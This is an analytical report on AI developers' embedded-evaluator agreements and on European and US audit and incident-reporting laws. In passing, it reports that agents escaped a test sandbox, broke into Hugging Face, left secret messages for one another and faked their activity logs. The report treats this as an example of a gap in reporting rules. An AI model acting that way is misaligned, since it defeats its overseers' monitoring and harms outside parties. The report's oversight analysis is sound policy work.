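Readers can't tell which judgement calls the investigators meant. The pressure would generally have made the report milder, so readers have more reason to doubt a reassuring finding than a damaging one. The main findings were damaging, and OpenAI didn't block them. The pressure is more likely to have affected the report's emphasis, or how hard the investigators pushed for things OpenAI hadn't offered.

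They did have more control than METR had two months earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's whole post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

### Promises and negotiations

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that pre-release testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack. The model behind most of the attack was never going to undergo such testing. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in arguing for earlier access.

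In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products to other companies through a joint business group announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that neither company's press release mentioned the potential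 conflict of interest. Accenture may be too big to depend on Anthropic's money, but a bad report from Faculty could make it harder for Accenture to sell Anthropic's products.

Negotiations over publication were harder than the promises suggested. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. One of the two said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

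Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions.

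These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, a group that would include most academics. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it matters only if "confidential" is defined fairly narrowly. For instance, a developer might consider its training details a valuable secret, while an evaluator might need them to explain why a model is dangerous.

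### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

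Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. These seem to include its partnership with Faculty, although Faculty was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator.

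A company has some reason to give new evaluators limited access at first, since it can't know in advance how they will handle its secrets. But the company also decides who moves up a tier, so an evaluator in the lowest tier that wants better terms has to impress the company it is evaluating. Anthropic can also stop evaluators in its lowest tier from publishing.

Six people can cover only a little of what a frontier developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared the six with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight that people had been asking for. Krell's objection is to the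 number of people, so Anthropic could address it by letting in more.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The table is based on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for METR and Goodfire, the parts of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quoted. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* supplies some details of Apollo's access. A dash means these sources don't cover the point.

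| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' training and controls | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Use the models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| Length | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December | — |
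| Access | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | Agreed models, code, training data, reasoning and rewards | A handful of models, their private reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI's models, through Goodfire's own software |
| Choice of people | — | OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | — |
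| Publication | Subject to redaction | Two reports, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study's scope was narrower than the broad survey of bad behaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on what it will cover.

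Apollo has some protection against OpenAI being selective about what it withholds. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report without redactions. The committee can therefore see whether OpenAI has hidden something important, but the public has to rely on the committee to act.

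The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Under Transluce's terms, the Hugging Face investigators could have published their results on GPT-5.6 Sol but not those on the research model behind 95% of the agents, so the public would not have learned most of what happened.

### How close is this to employee-like access?

Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The other agreements also fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices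 and commitments.

"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since an engineer, a lawyer and a safety researcher at the same company have very different access. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams is more useful because it identifies a particular group of employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which could mean a lot of access or very little.

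In September, before most of these agreements were made, evaluators published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have since signed it. The letter also said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture's sales work appears to break that condition.

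In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, it wanted evaluators experimenting on unreleased models to have, ideally, the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying similar questions. Of these requests, OpenAI's agreements come closest to meeting the one for openness, because Apollo and Transluce can both describe the limits they worked under. The agreements fall furthest short on private interviews.

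If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish even what it learns from approved employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the logs, it could report the shutdown. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the report's conclusions, but it could not disclose what the engineer had said.

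The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact. The approved list is harder to defend, because evaluators most need to hear from people who think the company has missed something, and those people may not be on it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but an employee who wants to raise a concern privately may not want to be named in such a request.

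The agreements do much better on time. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra model before release, OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are well above the minimum, even though Transluce's pilot runs over Christmas.

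AEF-1 also includes a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest, which evaluators answer when they publish. The answers show readers how much access an evaluator had, though they don't increase it. SecureBio's missing day became public because SecureBio had filled in such a disclosure. Transluce will report on its OpenAI pilot in the same way. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, so evaluators are largely setting their own standard. Someone outside the industry would need to decide whether 20 days is enough.

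### The dismissed researchers

By the time OpenAI announced the agreements, it had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. A company can reasonably punish an employee for giving outsiders information those outsiders have no right to see, even if the employee is working with an evaluator.

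All three criticised the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

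The published terms show that the access is narrower than Altman said it would be, which is the former employees' main complaint. Transluce, which accepted the terms, agrees. The former employees may be angry with the company that dismissed them, and they no longer see what happens inside, but this complaint doesn't depend on anything they alone know.

The dismissals could also affect evaluators who never met the three. An OpenAI employee who is unsure what they may tell Apollo now has a strong reason to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff clear written rules about what they can share. The protection from retaliation that the evaluators demand in their letter would go further.

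### The case for a first step

OpenAI says no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a longer follow-up in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Apollo describes its pilot as a first step towards broader access.

The terms have improved in some ways since June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's whole post. In August, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. By November, it had promised Apollo not to redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. These examples show that evaluators can negotiate better terms, but they come from three different projects, so they don't prove that OpenAI is becoming more open in general.

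thezvi takes what seems like the most sensible position, welcoming the work and the choice of partners while insisting that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Even a narrow assessment can find things that a system card would leave out. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception, the finding will be useful despite the lack of Slack access.

A narrow assessment could still mislead people who read only the headline. OpenAI can truthfully say that four independent organisations are examining its models, and many people will take this to mean that someone is checking whether the company is safe. Apollo warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The agreements mostly deal with access,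 and none of the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a release or change a model because of an evaluator's findings.

### Who pays, and who decides on the next invitation?

METR and Transluce don't take payment from the companies for this work, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts free use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, about 400 times the $1,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic usually award academics. OpenAI also raised METR's rate limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle for a model to process those 1,300 transcripts in under seven minutes at the average length assumed earlier. No non-profit could have done the same analysis in that time without OpenAI's help.

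An evaluator can therefore lose a great deal even if the company has never paid them a salary. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

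This pressure can affect even honest evaluators. Suppose an evaluator can publish either a blunt report or a gentler one that omits the harshest criticism. If the blunt report reduces the chance of another invitation from 80% to 40%, an honest evaluator might choose the gentler one because it expects to learn more next time. It will face the same choice then, so the harshest criticism may never be published. METR's footnote describes a very similar concern, though METR also worried about whether companies would invite other investigators.

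Paying the evaluator creates a more familiar conflict of interest, and may add to this one. Faculty could lose both a fee and future access if Anthropic dislikes its report. Goodfire has a different reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. According to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for a firm to criticise a company that might want to buy it later. Goodfire's work is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to technical help than to an audit.

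Non-profit evaluators that cover their own costs need donors. If those donors fear AI, the evaluator could feel pressure to find problems, while an evaluator that wants a company to invite it back could feel pressure not to. Publishing the test method in advance would help with both pressures, because it makes the method harder to change after the results are in.

More independent funding wouldn't solve the problem of access, because only developers can grant it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Without such a law, developers could still commit to a fixed number of assessments over several years and let someone else choose the evaluators. METR could then write a harsh report in the first year without risking its access in the second.

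### Where academics fit

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a university among its embedded evaluators. OpenAI chose three specialist evaluators and Goodfire, while Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others including Hugging Face. This isn't surprising, since METR and Apollo already worked with the companies and had staff who could move into an office at short notice, which is harder for professors with classes to teach.

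Some universities would probably find the terms acceptable. As Strauss and colleagues noted, academic partnerships often require the company's approval before publication, which is stricter than what OpenAI now asks of Apollo. Other terms would cause more trouble, especially for students:

- A PhD student who spent six weeks studying an internal-only model under Transluce's terms couldn't publish anything about it, so that part of the work would be useless for a thesis.
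- Reviewers at a journal or conference would have to judge a paper without seeing the redacted evidence, and nobody could repeat the experiment.
- A ban on working at two companies at once, if it applied to a whole research group, could prevent one student from taking an internship because another was embedded elsewhere.
- Transluce's pilot doesn't cover salaries, so a university group would have to find a grant and hope that the access was still available when the money arrived.

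A developer could reasonably screen evaluators for conflicts of interest, but this might exclude many of the best-qualified academics, since some have second jobs at its competitors or receive research funding from them.

Individual academics can get access more easily by contracting for an evaluator. Greenblatt, who worked for Redwood, joined the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR. A professor on sabbatical could spend four months as a contractor for METR or Apollo, which would deal with the developer. The university might still have to approve, but it wouldn't have to negotiate access or provide secure computers. The professor would bring expertise that a small evaluator may lack, such as experience with clinical trials, but would have to accept the terms the evaluator had agreed with the developer.

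Most academics will stay outside the companies. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outsiders with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators and outsiders will miss different things.

If 200 outsiders each have an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw in a public model, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will find it. An embedded team might have only a 50% chance, perhaps because nobody on it speaks the language in which the flaw appears. But if the flaw exists only in an internal model, outsiders have no chance of finding it, however many there are.

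The outsiders also have to differ from one another. If the 200 all used the same few public tests and so made only 20 independent attempts, their chance of finding the flaw would fall to 33%. Academics are therefore most useful when they study what embedded teams don't cover, such as less common languages or people who use a chatbot for years. A six-person team has to concentrate on a few questions, and in OpenAI's case they are all about whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. None of the four agreements would cover the harm to a fraud victim when a model did exactly what a criminal asked.

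Academics and embedded evaluators could also help each other. An academic who noticed a model behaving strangely could ask an embedded evaluator to look for the same behaviour in the developer's logs, and an embedded evaluator could turn an internal finding into a test for outsiders to run on the public model. OpenAI's current terms make it difficult for embedded evaluators to act on tips from academics. Apollo can investigate only agreed claims, models and periods, so it would often need OpenAI's permission to follow up a tip. Transluce can ask for additional access, and if OpenAI refuses, the academic may at least be able to read about the refusal in Transluce's report.

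## Do laws give outsiders a right to test?

A law could stop developers from turning evaluators away, or let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. Several laws in Europe and the United States now deal with testing or auditing AI models. They give powers to governments or impose duties on companies, but none gives university researchers a right to test a closed model.

### Who may test, and what they may see

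The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, and the European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out one way of complying. The Digital Services Act is an older EU law on online platforms and search engines. In the United States, Illinois passed an AI safety law, SB 315, in 2026, and California has passed three relevant laws since 2025. A dash means that the law, or its official summary, contains no rule on the point.

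| Law | Who may test or audit | What they may see | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | The Commission | — |
| EU Code, before release | Qualified independent evaluators | Whatever is "appropriate" | The developer chooses | A summary, where the risk calls for one |
| EU Code, after release | Independent evaluators | The strongest public version, its reasoning, and a version with few safeguards | The developer chooses, and access is free | Whatever the evaluators publish |
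| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 53 | — | — | — | The developer's own safety reports |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that the state approves | — | The client, if there is one | The auditors' methods |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | — | — | The auditors' registration details |
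| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | A platform's data | The regulator approves, and researchers fund their own work | The researchers' results |

### The EU's powers and its Code

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it has complied, or when the model may pose a "systemic risk", one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

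An academic can join the panel or run a test for the Commission, but only if they are independent of AI developers. This would rule out some professors with second jobs in industry. Academics who qualify would work for the Commission under the Act's confidentiality rules, so they couldn't freely publish the results.

The Code covers more routine testing. Developers who sign it agree to bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model that may pose a systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the three access levels for the Code, note that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

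The Code's terms for testing after release are better for academics. A developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and give an adequate number of them free access. It also promises not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. For the evaluators it accepts, this comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for. But the developer decides whom to accept, and it can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

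### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and reports. If a company's framework promises 50 tests for biological risk before each release, the auditor would check that the company ran them and acted on the results, but wouldn't have to assess whether the tests were good. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, but the company can insist that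 the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The law mentions "materials" but doesn't expressly let the auditor run the model.

The developer can pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but it can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so a university whose endowment holds Alphabet shares might be barred from auditing Google. The rule might also exclude Faculty, whose owner helps to sell Anthropic's products, or METR, which accepts free API credits.

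The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It chooses the redactions, but must explain them where it can do so without revealing the protected information. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, so academics can at least compare how different auditors work.

The Illinois law's penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think one of their more thorough audits would cost about that much. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for refusing access.

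### California's three laws

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, Mission Local reported. A draft of its successor, SB 53, restored the audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the new auditing industry could grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final version of SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

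In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set out how auditors can become "independent verification organizations". The law's definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so a university could apply. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit. Developers still have a reason to pay for an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider the fact that the company had one, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

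The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on the register will be able to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a professor who tests a public chatbot for a paper won't have to register.

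Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

A member of the House introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal to require audits of frontier companies. Its provisions on the four questions in the table could change before any vote, and it gives nobody access until it passes. If it passes, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal audits are at least roughly as demanding.

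The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the voluntary counterpart to these laws. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not the fine it could face for breaking the Illinois law.

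### A duty to be audited is not a right to investigate

The Illinois law requires developers to undergo audits but doesn't give outside researchers a right to test their models, much as financial audit requirements for large companies don't entitle an economist to read their books. If a professor suspects that a developer's model deceives users who write in Polish, she can offer to audit the company, but it can hire someone else. That auditor has no duty to look into her question, and she can't appeal.

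Even if the company hired her, she would be providing a service with a set scope. She would have to check the company's compliance with the whole section, leave her notes behind if asked, and let the company redact the report before publishing it. The work might be a useful public service, but a PhD student couldn't base a thesis on it.

Outsiders do gain something from these duties. Illinois requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a professor's tests on the public model contradict a company's claim about such a risk, she can now report her evidence to the attorney general as well as publish it.

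### An attack that nobody had to report

A law that relies on companies to report their own incidents can also miss serious ones. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Illinois uses the same four categories of incident as California. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation, not an official ruling.

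| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | No, because this requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
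| A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is a natural reading of the last category, though another may be possible. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that the test wasn't designed to bring out that deception, but would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

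The gap results partly from lawmakers' choices. Before passing SB 53, they limited some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The state's emergency office replied that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and Newsom's office said that lawmakers had designed it to be updated. Both replies are reasonable in principle, but if agents can escape a test and break into another company without triggering the law, its threshold is too high to give officials much warning.

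Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but only if they meet the law's definition. A wider definition wouldn't help academics much, because the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029, the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Illinois must also set up a way for any member of the public, including academics, to report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

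### The right to platform data in Europe

The nearest thing to a researcher's right of access is in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. The procedure for getting their internal data works like this:

1. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, or goes through the regulator in their own country.
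2. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary for studying systemic risks in the EU, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
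5. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.

This reverses the usual arrangement, because a public body decides who qualifies and the company has to justify its objections. Researchers also keep control of their questions and conclusions.

This route is slow. The Commission's 2025 delegated act, which filled in the details and opened the route on 29 October that year, gives the regulator 80 working days to decide on an application. If everyone took the maximum time, a researcher who applied on the day an AI model was released would wait about 16 weeks for that decision and another month for the platform's objections, or nearly five months in total.

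Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right, which they have had longer to use, to data that are already public on a platform. Platforms have often resisted it. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that regulators are willing to enforce the right, but it came more than two years after the right took effect for the largest platforms, long enough for a research grant to run out.

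### Does it reach chatbots?

Article 40 clearly covers AI features inside a designated service. A researcher could ask X for data on how people use its chatbot, Grok, in public posts, or ask Google for data on the AI summaries in its search results. The Commission took this view in March 2024, when it asked eight designated services, including X and Google Search, how they managed the risks of generative AI.

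The law is harder to apply to a standalone chatbot, because it covers services that spread users' content to the public or search the web, and a private conversation with Claude does neither. ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI reported that this feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold. But the duty to share data begins only after the Commission designates the service, and designating the search feature might not cover conversations that don't use it.

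If Article 40 did apply to a chatbot, it could help more with the data gap than the access gap. Researchers could request records of how often safeguards triggered, or the results of tests on new features, which the delegated act gives as an example of relevant data. They couldn't use it to demand the model's weights, test an unreleased model or avoid suspension for trying to get past its safeguards. A law for AI models would have to add those rights.

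### Objections to a legal right of access

Companies object mainly on trade-secret grounds, as they did in the talks over embedded evaluators. Illinois addresses this by letting companies confine audits to their premises and restrict what auditors take away. Article 40 lets the regulator narrow a request or accept a substitute. These rules would work less well for academics in general, since hundreds of research groups can't all work on site at a company like OpenAI.

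The security objection is stronger for deep access than for most academic work. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak ways around the company's filters. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and access limited to what the task requires, measures they say other industries already use. They think the risks can "likely" be reduced enough, but some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward to use on large models. A legal right could therefore start with usage data and extra queries, which carry less risk than weights.

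Cost is a weak objection from the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic annual audit would cost around 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by Illinois law. Staff time may be harder to spare, since few employees know how to set up secure access. Standard terms and a single contact person for evaluators would help.

The cost to smaller auditors could be more serious. A California agency estimated that running an auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill. But if fees from 50 auditors had to cover even the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would keep out most university groups.

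A weak audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. There are few experienced AI auditors, and a company that can choose among them has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

Delaying the rules until better auditors exist, as the SB 53 draft did, might not work, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. Registers and conflict-of-interest rules can remove the worst auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient of the rest. To prevent that, a regulator would have to assign auditors or pick them at random from an approved list. Goyal and colleagues also want rules to specify the data and compute an auditor needs, as well as the access. Under the Illinois law, a company could show an auditor every relevant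 document without paying for any extra tests.
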